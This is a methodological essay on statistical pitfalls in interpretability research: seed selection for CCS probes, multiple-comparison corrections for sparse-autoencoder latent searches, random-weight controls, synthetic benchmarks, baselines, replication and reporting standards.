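The last experiment shows why the selection rule matters. Suppose half of all seeds learn the correct topic, with no lower loss than the rest. Keeping the seed with the lowest loss out of ten then gives a correct probe half of the time, so a paper that reports only this probe will show either a success or a failure. Keeping the seed with the highest test accuracy gives a correct probe in $1 - 0.5^{10} = 99.9\%$ of cases, which would make CCS look almost perfectly reliable. The two groups are visible only if the paper plots all the seeds.

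Nearly all seeds can find the same wrong feature, as with Alice's stated opinion. More seeds or a better selection rule wouldn't help in that case.

Researchers can also select among prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues compared three reasonable prompts. Two that instruct the reader to interpret questions literally gave higher accuracy than the default. A researcher who tried all three and published the most accurate result would have used the test labels to choose the prompt.

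These results vary between models. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words, and Alice's opinion had a clear effect only when it was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe in that experiment may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the proposed answer, rather than represent her opinion.

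*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as first removing the most prominent difference within a contrast pair, which is the wording of the answer. The next most prominent difference may or may not be knowledge.

### Searching through 65,536 latents

CCS chooses among ten runs, but a search through a sparse autoencoder can involve tens of thousands of candidates. If a researcher tests 65,536 latents for a link with sarcasm and none is linked to it, about $0.05 \times 65{,}536 \approx 3{,}277$ of them will still have a p-value below 0.05.

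The best of many latents can look accurate by chance. Suppose a researcher has 200 labelled texts, half of them sarcastic, and each latent's predictions are effectively coin tosses. The most accurate latent will be right about 65% of the time on these texts, but only half the time on new ones.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests $m$:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}.$$

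The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the chances for the individual tests, so it is at most 5%, even if the latents are correlated. A latent must now differ from zero by 4.95 standard errors instead of 1.96. Detecting the same effect with 80% power therefore takes about four times as many texts.

Shuffling the labels gives a significance threshold that accounts for correlations between latents. Researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search, and record the best score, perhaps a thousand times. The best score with the original labels is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the best scores from the shuffled runs. If the texts come in groups, such as passages from the same document, the shuffling has to preserve that grouping.

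When researchers want a list of promising latents rather than certainty about each one, they can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Choose the acceptable rate $q$, for example 5%.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$, and keep the first $k$ latents.

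Suppose ten latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030 and five values above 0.2. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the first five Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure keeps four latents. At the same 5% level, a Bonferroni correction would keep two latents, and an uncorrected test would keep five.

The threshold rises with the number of latents that pass. If 500 of 65,536 latents pass, the threshold is about 0.0004, and chance alone would produce about 25 passing latents, or 5% of the list. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. To keep it under arbitrary correlations, researchers have to divide $q$ by about 11.7 for 65,536 latents. The rate applies to the whole list, so a researcher who picks one latent from it for a case study can't assume a 5% chance of error for that latent.

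These corrections all require researchers to know how many things they tried. Often nobody counts, because the search included browsing latents by eye, changing the prompt and trying other layers. Splitting the data works even without a count. Researchers search freely on one half of the documents, choose a latent and a test, and apply that test once to the other half at the ordinary 5% level. If they return to the search after seeing the result, they need new documents for the next test.

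*Sparse probing* in SAEBench already splits its data this way, selecting latents on training texts and reporting accuracy on unseen ones. When the number of candidates searched can be counted, splitting has less power than correcting for that number. With a Bonferroni correction, a single real latent among 65,536 has an 80% chance of passing if its effect is 5.8 standard errors, measured on all the data. With splitting, the effect must be about 7.5 of those same standard errors for the latent to have an 80% chance of ranking first on one half of the data and then passing the test on the other.

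Choosing among measures has a similar effect on a smaller scale. A new method that is no better than its rival has an 18% chance of a significant lead on at least one of eight independent measures.

### The dead salmon

In a well-known example from brain research, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations. The standard analysis found small regions of its brain whose signals predicted the situations, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number.

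In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has a similar problem with deeper causes. They point out that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. They think that correcting for the number of tests, which would have been enough for the salmon, is not enough for language models because the available measurements often fit many incompatible explanations equally well.

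They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation $e$ is a simplified model that predicts the answers to questions $q$ about a network, such as what happens to the output if someone changes a certain activation. Its quality is its average error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $\mu$ says which questions matter and how often they occur, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the difference. If exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, more data won't separate them, and an honest report would give the whole set. CCS is a clear example, since probes for truth and for bananas can have equally low losses.

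One objection to this demand is that some ties are harmless. Burns said Roger's twenty directions would be roughly equivalent for his purposes if they all sorted statements in about the same way. Méloux and colleagues allow for acceptable symmetries, but researchers still have to decide which differences are acceptable and choose the questions, the permitted explanations and the error measure. If they make these choices after seeing the results, they have another way to influence which result comes out best.

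The claim that non-identifiability is the common cause of the field's problems also goes further than the evidence. Small samples of latents or seeds cause false gains that shrink with more data, while ties between explanations remain. Méloux and colleagues note that some questions are already identifiable, such as the effect of a specified intervention on a model's output. They call their framework tentative and describe ruling out dead salmons as a very low bar.

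Their own demonstration has a multiple-comparisons problem. They trained probes for parts of speech on each of the twelve layers of BERT, a language model, and report that only the middle layers beat 20 randomised networks. With 20 networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, so no layer could have passed a Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/12 \approx 0.004$, which would have required at least 239 randomised networks. Comparing BERT's best layer with the best layer of each randomised network would have accounted for the search across layers with only the original 20.

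## Controls that a real gain must beat

A gain can persist across training seeds, large samples and long runs and still have nothing to do with what the language model learned. Repeating a measurement shows that a score is precise, but it may still depend mostly on the texts or on the test itself. Researchers can check this with a control, a deliberately uninformative or degraded version of the model or the method. The dead salmon served as a control in the brain scanner. If a control scores as well as the original, the score does not support the claim.

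### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. A model with random weights has learned nothing from text, so an autoencoder trained on it should not find learned concepts. The versions differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input:

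| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Original | Original |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each original weight matrix | Original |
| Re-randomised throughout | The same kind of noise | The same kind of noise |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | Values before training |
| Noise control | Original | Fresh Gaussian noise each time a token occurs |

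The researchers trained the TopK autoencoders, with $k = 32$, on 100 million tokens and scored 100 latents from each by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. On Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively low. Reconstruction measures for the trained and random models were also closer to each other than to those for the noise control.

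Scores can overlap even when there is a real difference between the models. If the scores of individual latents vary as much as in Chanin's audit, two averages over 100 latents must differ by about 0.026 for the difference to be significant. Heap and colleagues used five seeds only for the smallest model, so they could have missed a small advantage for the larger trained models.

They suggest one reason why random networks yield describable latents. Suppose the embeddings are sums of a few active features, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions, most entries of $z$ are zero and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

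$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and an autoencoder can still find them. The derivation covers only linear steps. In small simulations, random layers with a nonlinearity also seemed to preserve this sparse structure, and perhaps to strengthen it. The noise control destroys the structure because it gives a word like "papers" a different vector every time.

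Defenders of autoencoders replied that the scoring was flawed. A latent that responds to a single token is the easiest kind to describe, and a judge who reads "the word papers" can predict its activity almost perfectly. The examples that Heap and colleagues print fit this explanation, because all nine latents from random models respond to one token each, such as "trainers", "Fest" or "small". However, two of the three examples from the trained model also respond mainly to one word.

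Anthropic had tried a random-weight control on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In the random model, many latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for them. Autointerpretability scores did separate the trained model from the random one there, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge.

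An average score can hide the difference between a trained model's latents and a random model's. Suppose single-token latents score 0.90, latents for broader concepts 0.75 and meaningless latents 0.55. A trained model whose latents are half single-token and half broader would average 0.825. A random model with 80% single-token latents and 20% meaningless ones would average 0.83.

Heap and colleagues looked for such a difference by measuring how widely each latent's activity spreads over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

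$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

The entropy of a latent's token distribution is 0 bits if the latent responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained models, this entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise. High entropy alone is weak evidence, because the noise control had it too. But on Pythia-6.9B, only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high fuzzing score.

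The reply is therefore largely right about the autoencoders, but it doesn't help a paper whose evidence is the average score. Heap and colleagues later shifted their own emphasis to the metrics. Their paper appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but they published it at the ICLR conference in 2026 under a title about the metrics.

The same control can test a gain between two methods. Suppose method B scores 0.84 and method A 0.82 on a trained model, but B also leads on a random copy, by 0.80 to 0.78. The part of the gain that depends on what the model learned is

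$$(B_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{trained}}) - (B_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{random}}) = 0.02 - 0.02 = 0.$$

B may still be better at representing sparse data in general, but these scores are not evidence that it is better at finding learned features. This calculation uses four noisy scores, as does the test of whether a gap changes with training length, so the threshold for the autointerpretability score is again about 0.022.

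### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They trained three kinds of baseline:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions keep their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
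- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random start must stay at or above 0.8.

The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for autointerpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The next table shows BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

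| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and the RAVEL score of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen one. Choosing the best baseline separately for each measure favours the baselines, just as reporting only the best run favours a new method.

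The word "match" is also too strong for the statistical results. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 one-sided tests per measure, across two designs, three model layers and five kinds of baseline. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 tests of variance explained, 21 of the 30 for sparse probing with one latent, and 20 of the 30 for RAVEL. The gap was therefore non-significant in 19 of the 60 probing and RAVEL tests, which is nearly a third, although they describe it as roughly a quarter. They did not test probing with five latents. The same test applied there gives a p-value of about 0.025 for the trained autoencoder's lead over the best baseline in the table.

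With only three runs per method, the non-significant results don't show that the methods perform equally. For RAVEL, the soft-frozen decoder leads by 0.008, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.11. On layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because its cause score would be near 0 and its isolation score near 1. So hardly any edits seem to have worked at that layer, with or without full training.

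Sparse probing and autointerpretability depend only on the encoder, so the frozen encoder is the right control for them. The frozen decoder's score of 0.692 doesn't show that random latents are good at recognising concepts, because its encoder was trained. The frozen encoder scored 0.638 on probing, and only about 30% of its latents had an autointerpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

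The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction that has moved as far as the rule allows is

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

where $d_0$ is the random start and $u$ is any unit vector at right angles to it. If $u$ points along a real feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance of less than one in $10^{315}$ of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starts. That rules out an exact match, but a cosine of 0.6 is far from chance in 2,304 dimensions.

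Partial learning does not fully explain these results, however. Korznikov and colleagues also raised the required cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, which leaves a cosine of only about 0.3 with a feature at right angles to that direction. The sparse probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681. If directions this close to random lose so little, RAVEL in particular is hard to use as evidence for individual features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

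### Shuffled and untrained autoencoders

Chanin damaged a finished autoencoder, the Gemma Scope one with about 16,000 latents. In one version he shuffled the decoder, so that every latent still detects the same thing but writes back another latent's direction. The other version has random weights and a threshold tuned to keep about 125 latents active, as in the original. The scores are averages over three evaluations in the reduced configuration described earlier, so they can be compared only with one another:

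| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling ruins the autoencoder's reconstructions but doesn't change the first three scores, because they use only the encoder. These scores can therefore support a claim that latents detect concepts, but not a claim that adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations will produce the concept.

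The random version provides the baseline for each metric. On sparse probing, the original scores 0.858 and the version with random weights scores 0.744, so training contributes 0.114, much less than the original's 0.358 advantage over guessing. With thousands of random latents to choose from, the probe can find a few that happen to correlate with a concept. On autointerpretability, the random version scores 0.694, slightly less than the 0.71 a judge would get by always answering "no".

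It is doubtful that TPP distinguishes the shuffled decoder from the original by much more than the noise, though Chanin concludes that RAVEL, SCR and TPP all do. The original's mean TPP score was 0.046, with a standard deviation of 0.029 across three scores, and the shuffled decoder's mean was 0.004. A non-pooled t-test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.12.

### Data with known features

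A score can fall when researchers break an autoencoder and still rank working autoencoders incorrectly. Testing the ranking requires data whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides such data by generating artificial activations from a list of features. Chanin's audit used the standard version, which has 16,384 features, each with a random direction. Some features are active much more often than others. Two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Each activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by a random strength, plus a constant.

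Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, using five designs at seven sparsity levels each. Each had 4,096 latents, so he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. He measured true quality by matching learned directions one-to-one with the true directions and averaging their cosines. PW-MCC is calculated the same way, but it compares two training runs.

He then computed the Spearman rank correlation between each benchmark score and true quality. Without ties, for $n$ autoencoders it is

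$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between autoencoder $i$'s rank by the score and its rank by true quality. If a score swaps the two best of four autoencoders and gets the others right, $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1.

The table gives the correlations for each score at three settings, which are $k$ = 1, 4 and 16 for sparse probing and $N$ = 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR. The rows marked "rare features" are a negative control that uses features outside the most frequent 4,096. The autoencoders have no room to represent these rarer features individually, so the correlations in those rows should be near zero.

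| Score | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, rare features | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing behaves as it should. TPP tracks quality better on features the autoencoders were not expected to learn than on features they were expected to learn. SCR at $N = 500$ tends to rank better autoencoders lower, which adds to the doubts about scores that fall during training.

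Chanin also built a perfect dictionary, with the true directions as its decoder and the true activations as its latent values. At the standard setting of $N = 10$, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on SCR, so a new method could raise its SCR score by representing the true features less accurately. The perfect dictionary may score low because it represents the unwanted feature with one or two latents, so zeroing ten also removes several that the classifier needs.

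The correlations alone are not enough to reject SCR at $N = 10$, because its 0.65 is close to the 0.70 for sparse probing with one latent. With 35 autoencoders, the 95% confidence interval around 0.65 is roughly 0.4 to 0.8, and probably wider because the autoencoders come from only five designs. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often or how strongly the artificial features were active. But each of those checks used only five autoencoders, so even a correlation of 0.90 has a two-sided p-value of 0.08.

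Sparse probing scores are too close to the maximum to show much gain among good autoencoders. At $k = 16$, nearly all the trained autoencoders exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Autointerpretability and RAVEL have not been tested in this way because they need real text and a real language model.

Korznikov and colleagues found that designs with similar reconstruction scores can differ widely in how many features they recover. They generated artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were active far more often than others, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%.

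Success on artificial data does not guarantee success on a language model. On real activations, the frozen baselines came about as close to TopK as to the other designs, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data came from the artificial set-up. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. Its activations are constructed as sums of feature directions, so a design that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a language model, whose activations may not have that structure.

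### Supervised baselines

Random controls test whether a score depends on learning. An autoencoder that is claimed to be useful for a task must also be compared with the simplest method that does the same task, which is often a supervised one. In Chanin's summary of the main result for probing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on autoencoder latents did worse than plain logistic regression, including when labels were scarce or wrong and when the test data differed from the training data.

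The choice of baseline can turn a gain into a loss, even though the method's own score stays the same. The next table combines Chanin's sparse probing result with the CCS results of Burns and colleagues:

| Method | Baseline | Baseline's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, 0.858 | Guessing | 0.500 | +0.358 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 0.858 | Autoencoder with random weights | 0.744 | +0.114 |
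| CCS, 71.2% | Asking the model directly | 67.2% | +4.0 points |
| CCS, 71.2% | Principal component | 70.1% | +1.1 points |
| CCS, 71.2% | Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | −12.5 points |

These comparisons are all valid, but they support different claims. If a supervised probe beats CCS, that refutes the claim that CCS is the best way to detect truth when labels are available, but not the claim that CCS finds something without labels, since the probe needs them. Likewise, an autoencoder might lose every test on labelled concepts and still be useful for finding a concept nobody had thought to label, though those tests can't establish that.

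Steering is a more disputed example. *AxBench* (2025) tests how well different methods make a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Autoencoders did worse than both prompting the model to mention the concept and steering with the difference between the mean activations of texts with and without the concept.

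Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark did not do autoencoders justice. They steer by fixing latent $f$ at a chosen value $\alpha$ and keeping the reconstruction error, which amounts to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f,$$

where $z_f$ is the latent's original value and $d_f$ its decoder direction. By their account, *AxBench* used one steering strength for all latents. They chose the best of twenty strengths for each latent separately, with cross-validation, so the reported score comes from answers that did not influence the choice.

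They also replaced the automatic descriptions of latents with tags that people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. On Gemma-2-9B, tags from several sites gave steering scores close to those of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights.

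The paper's full title says that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting, the simplest baseline, still scored higher. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested their autoencoders on the new labels but took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, which used other concepts. Prompting also improved on the new labels, possibly because they are simpler, so LoRA might have improved too.

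Part of the autoencoders' improvement came from choosing better latents. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original automatic descriptions. Selecting latents is a legitimate way to use an autoencoder, but it makes the method partly supervised, because human tags determine which latents to use. A fair comparison would give LoRA and the difference-in-means method the same tagged posts and test them on the same concepts.

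## What a study should run and report, and what it costs

Controls, long runs and several seeds all take compute, and conference rules let authors decide how much to use. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist. In the 2025 edition, they must state whether their paper gives error bars or other information about statistical significance for its main experiments. Under the guidelines, authors should state which sources of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the checklist's example of a good reason is that error bars would take too much compute.

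The checklist doesn't specify which source of variation matters for which claim. A team could rescore one trained autoencoder five times, describe the error bar correctly, answer "yes", and still claim in the abstract that its method is better.

### What recent papers rest on

Three papers from 2026 that propose new label-free methods show how much the evidence can differ:

| Paper | Headline claim | Language model | Trained models behind it |
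|---|---|---|---|
| Dalili and Mahdavi | SASA shows less absorption than ordinary autoencoders | GPT-2, Mistral-7B | Three seeds on GPT-2, which may be evaluation seeds; a published baseline on Mistral-7B |
| Jedryszek and Crook | A weight penalty makes latents more stable and steering more successful | Pythia-70M | Three runs per setting for stability; one autoencoder of each kind for steering |
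| Balasubramanian and Feizi | Looking up similar activations beats trained methods | Gemma-2-9B | One released autoencoder and one released activation oracle |

The strength of the evidence can also vary within a paper. Dalili and Mahdavi open with a case study of month names in Mistral-7B, but they claim matched budgets only for their GPT-2 comparisons. In the case study, 12 latents account for 28% of a published autoencoder's activity on month names, while two groups account for 67% of the activity in SASA. But they chose the 12 from 77 latents and the two from eight groups, so these shares would be 16% and 25% if activity were spread evenly.

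*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026), the third paper in the table, presents HARP, a method that needs no training. A language model searches a database of 26 million activations for ones similar to the activation it has to explain. It reads the texts they came from, names a common theme, subtracts that theme's direction and searches again. One of the baselines is an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation. Fine-tuning also depends on a random seed, so an oracle trained with a different seed might answer differently. The results support the claim that HARP beats the particular oracle and autoencoder tested. To support its wider suggestion that current training-based methods don't extract insights beyond their training data, the paper would need several trained models of each kind.

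One of HARP's headline gains is 0.10 in AUC on hard negatives, which are texts close to a concept's topic that don't contain the concept. The test uses ten concepts with two to eight hard negatives each, so at most 80 such texts. If the AUC were about 0.8 and each concept had five hard negatives and 36 positives, one method's average AUC across the concepts would have a standard error of about 0.03 from the sampling of texts alone. The gain is probably larger than that noise, but ten is a small sample of concepts.

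Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that their first database covered legal texts poorly, which hurt results on summaries of congressional bills. They added legal documents, and performance recovered. They could do this without retraining, which is an advantage. However, they seem to have made the change after seeing how HARP did on the bills, and the baselines got no second attempt.

Training lengths also vary, from 100 million tokens in Heap and colleagues' study to 1.5 billion in Chanin's longest runs. Balasubramanian and Feizi estimate that the public autoencoder in their comparison was trained on about a billion activations.

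These papers are a small, non-random sample, so they can't show how common any practice is. Barez and colleagues judge that few comparisons deal rigorously with seed noise, but they give no count. A systematic audit would draw papers at random from several conferences and record the number of training runs, the language models and the training length behind each headline claim.

### Four ways to repeat a study

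People use the word "replication" for several different activities:

| Activity | What stays the same | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Code, data, seeds, language model | Copying errors, missing files, dependence on software versions |
| Retraining with new seeds | Code, data, language model | A lucky training run |
| Independent reimplementation | The published description of the method | Bugs and undocumented choices in the original code |
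| Repetition on another model | The method | Dependence on one language model |

Rerunning the code with the same seeds is the weakest check on a claimed gain, because it reproduces any gain that came from lucky seeds. Even this check can fail if the code doesn't run. Chanin found that SAEBench's RAVEL evaluation crashed under version 5.6.2 of the transformers library, where one function returns its result in a different format, and had to patch the code to complete any RAVEL run.

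Repeating a study with new training seeds can show that a result depended on a lucky run, but it cannot reveal a bug in the code, because every run has the same bug. Reimplementing the method can reveal the bug, though if the results differ, the error may be in either version. A failed replication is easier to explain when only one thing has changed. Reimplementing the method on a different language model changes both the code and the model, so a success is more informative than a failure, which could come from either change.

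### Replicating Anthropic's dictionary learning

Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* is a reimplementation of this kind. Anthropic had reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a sparse autoencoder could find interpretable latents in a one-layer transformer. Nanda wrote new code and used a different one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. He trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on two billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on a single A6000 workstation graphics card.

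The autoencoder scored 92% on loss recovered. Replacing the neurons' activity with its average, which carries no information about the text, scored 25%. Measured from that stricter baseline, the autoencoder recovered $(0.92 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) \approx 89\%$.

Six of the first eight latents that Nanda inspected seemed interpretable, including one for headlines in title case. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 35% to 97%. He acknowledges that he made the judgements himself, without a formal procedure. He also drew the eight only from latents with normal frequencies. About 60% of the latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these did not seem interpretable. In Anthropic's autoencoder, only 7% were that rare and another 4% were never active.

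The replication therefore supports the qualitative claim that the technique finds many interpretable latents, and shows that the claim doesn't depend on Anthropic's code or model. It can't confirm a percentage, and too much changed at once to tell why the results for rare latents differed. Nanda suspects the cause is his simpler way of restarting rare latents, but he also reports a bug. He removed the part of each training step parallel to the decoder direction but never reset the direction's length to one. The remaining part, at right angles to the direction, still lengthens it, which weakens the sparsity penalty.

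The rare latents also show why agreement between two training seeds is limited evidence that a language model uses a direction. Their encoder directions were nearly identical, and an autoencoder trained with another seed found almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was real. A commenter suggested instead that the penalty pushes useless latents towards whichever direction makes them active least often, so every run on the same activations would find that direction whether or not the language model uses it. When Nanda blocked the direction, the rare latents gathered around a new one. This fits the commenter's explanation, which Nanda called persuasive. Nanda had published the trained weights, so the commenter could check part of the explanation, with mixed results.

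### When a finding carries over to another model

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it means for two language models to share a mechanism. He lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They appear at the same point in training.
- They sit at a similar depth.
- They connect to other parts in the same way.
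- They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested the second and third on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that let one token draw on others. He looked for heads that mostly attend to the token immediately before, using four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training seeds for each size. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in all of the models. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others.

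The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Correlations this high are easy to get, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also found that the heads appeared earlier in larger models. The p-values for that result are small, but it is based on only four sizes from one model family. He did not test whether the heads contribute to the models' predictions.

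In autoencoder studies, a result from layer 12 of one model has no obvious counterpart in another, because the relevant layer can vary between models. Researchers can fix a rule for matching layers before they start, such as using the same relative depth. Trying every layer of the second model and keeping the best one would bring back the selection problem.

The Pythia seeds also let a study vary the language model's training run, which autoencoder comparisons usually hold constant. A team could train one autoencoder of each method on each of the nine seeds of Pythia-160M and analyse the nine differences between the methods. Trott notes that most language models come with only one seed, so this is practical mainly for small research models.

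### Proposed standards

Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability results on five dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, its stability, its causal validity, and its usefulness to people. For stability across $K$ seeds they define

$$\text{Seed-Stability} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\text{Align}(\mathcal{F}_i, \mathcal{F}_j),$$

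where $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the set of latents from seed $i$ and $\text{Align}$ is a measure of similarity that the researcher chooses. That choice can decide the result, since PW-MCC and the share of shared latents can differ widely for the same runs.

They also define a measure of sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate or the sparsity level:

$$\text{HP-Sensitivity} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{mean score}}.$$

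The gap between the highest and lowest score grows with the number of settings tried, even if the settings make no difference. With a mean of 0.80 and noise of 0.01, the expected sensitivity is 0.021 for three settings and 0.038 for ten. Researchers who try more settings will therefore tend to report higher sensitivity. The standard deviation over settings avoids this problem. Dividing by the mean also inflates sensitivity when scores are near zero, as with TPP's relative noise.

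Barez and colleagues propose using "several" seeds but set no minimum. They acknowledge that their thresholds lack a firm basis and that the full protocol could require too many resources for large studies.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results were not comparable because their procedures differed. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a public platform that collects critiques, negative results and replications at any time after publication, turns good practice into guidelines, and records which earlier results each claim depends on.

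Barez, Lan and Oozeer worked on both proposals, which complement each other. A list of measures improves a single paper, and a record of dependencies helps when an early result turns out to be wrong. For example, a platform that tracked dependencies could warn everyone who had used Chanin's incorrect thresholds for repeated evaluations. Commenters on Nanda's post did some of this work informally. However, a platform needs people willing to review others' results for little credit, and it can't supply training runs that nobody did.

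### A full comparison with five seeds per method

Chanin's compute figures can be used to estimate the time and money needed to compare two autoencoder designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. One run on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, and one on 300 million tokens took about three. Twenty passes through the six evaluations took about 40 hours, or two hours per pass. The language models that write and judge descriptions cost $30 in total. Half of the passes left out RAVEL, so a full pass on Gemma takes slightly more than two hours.

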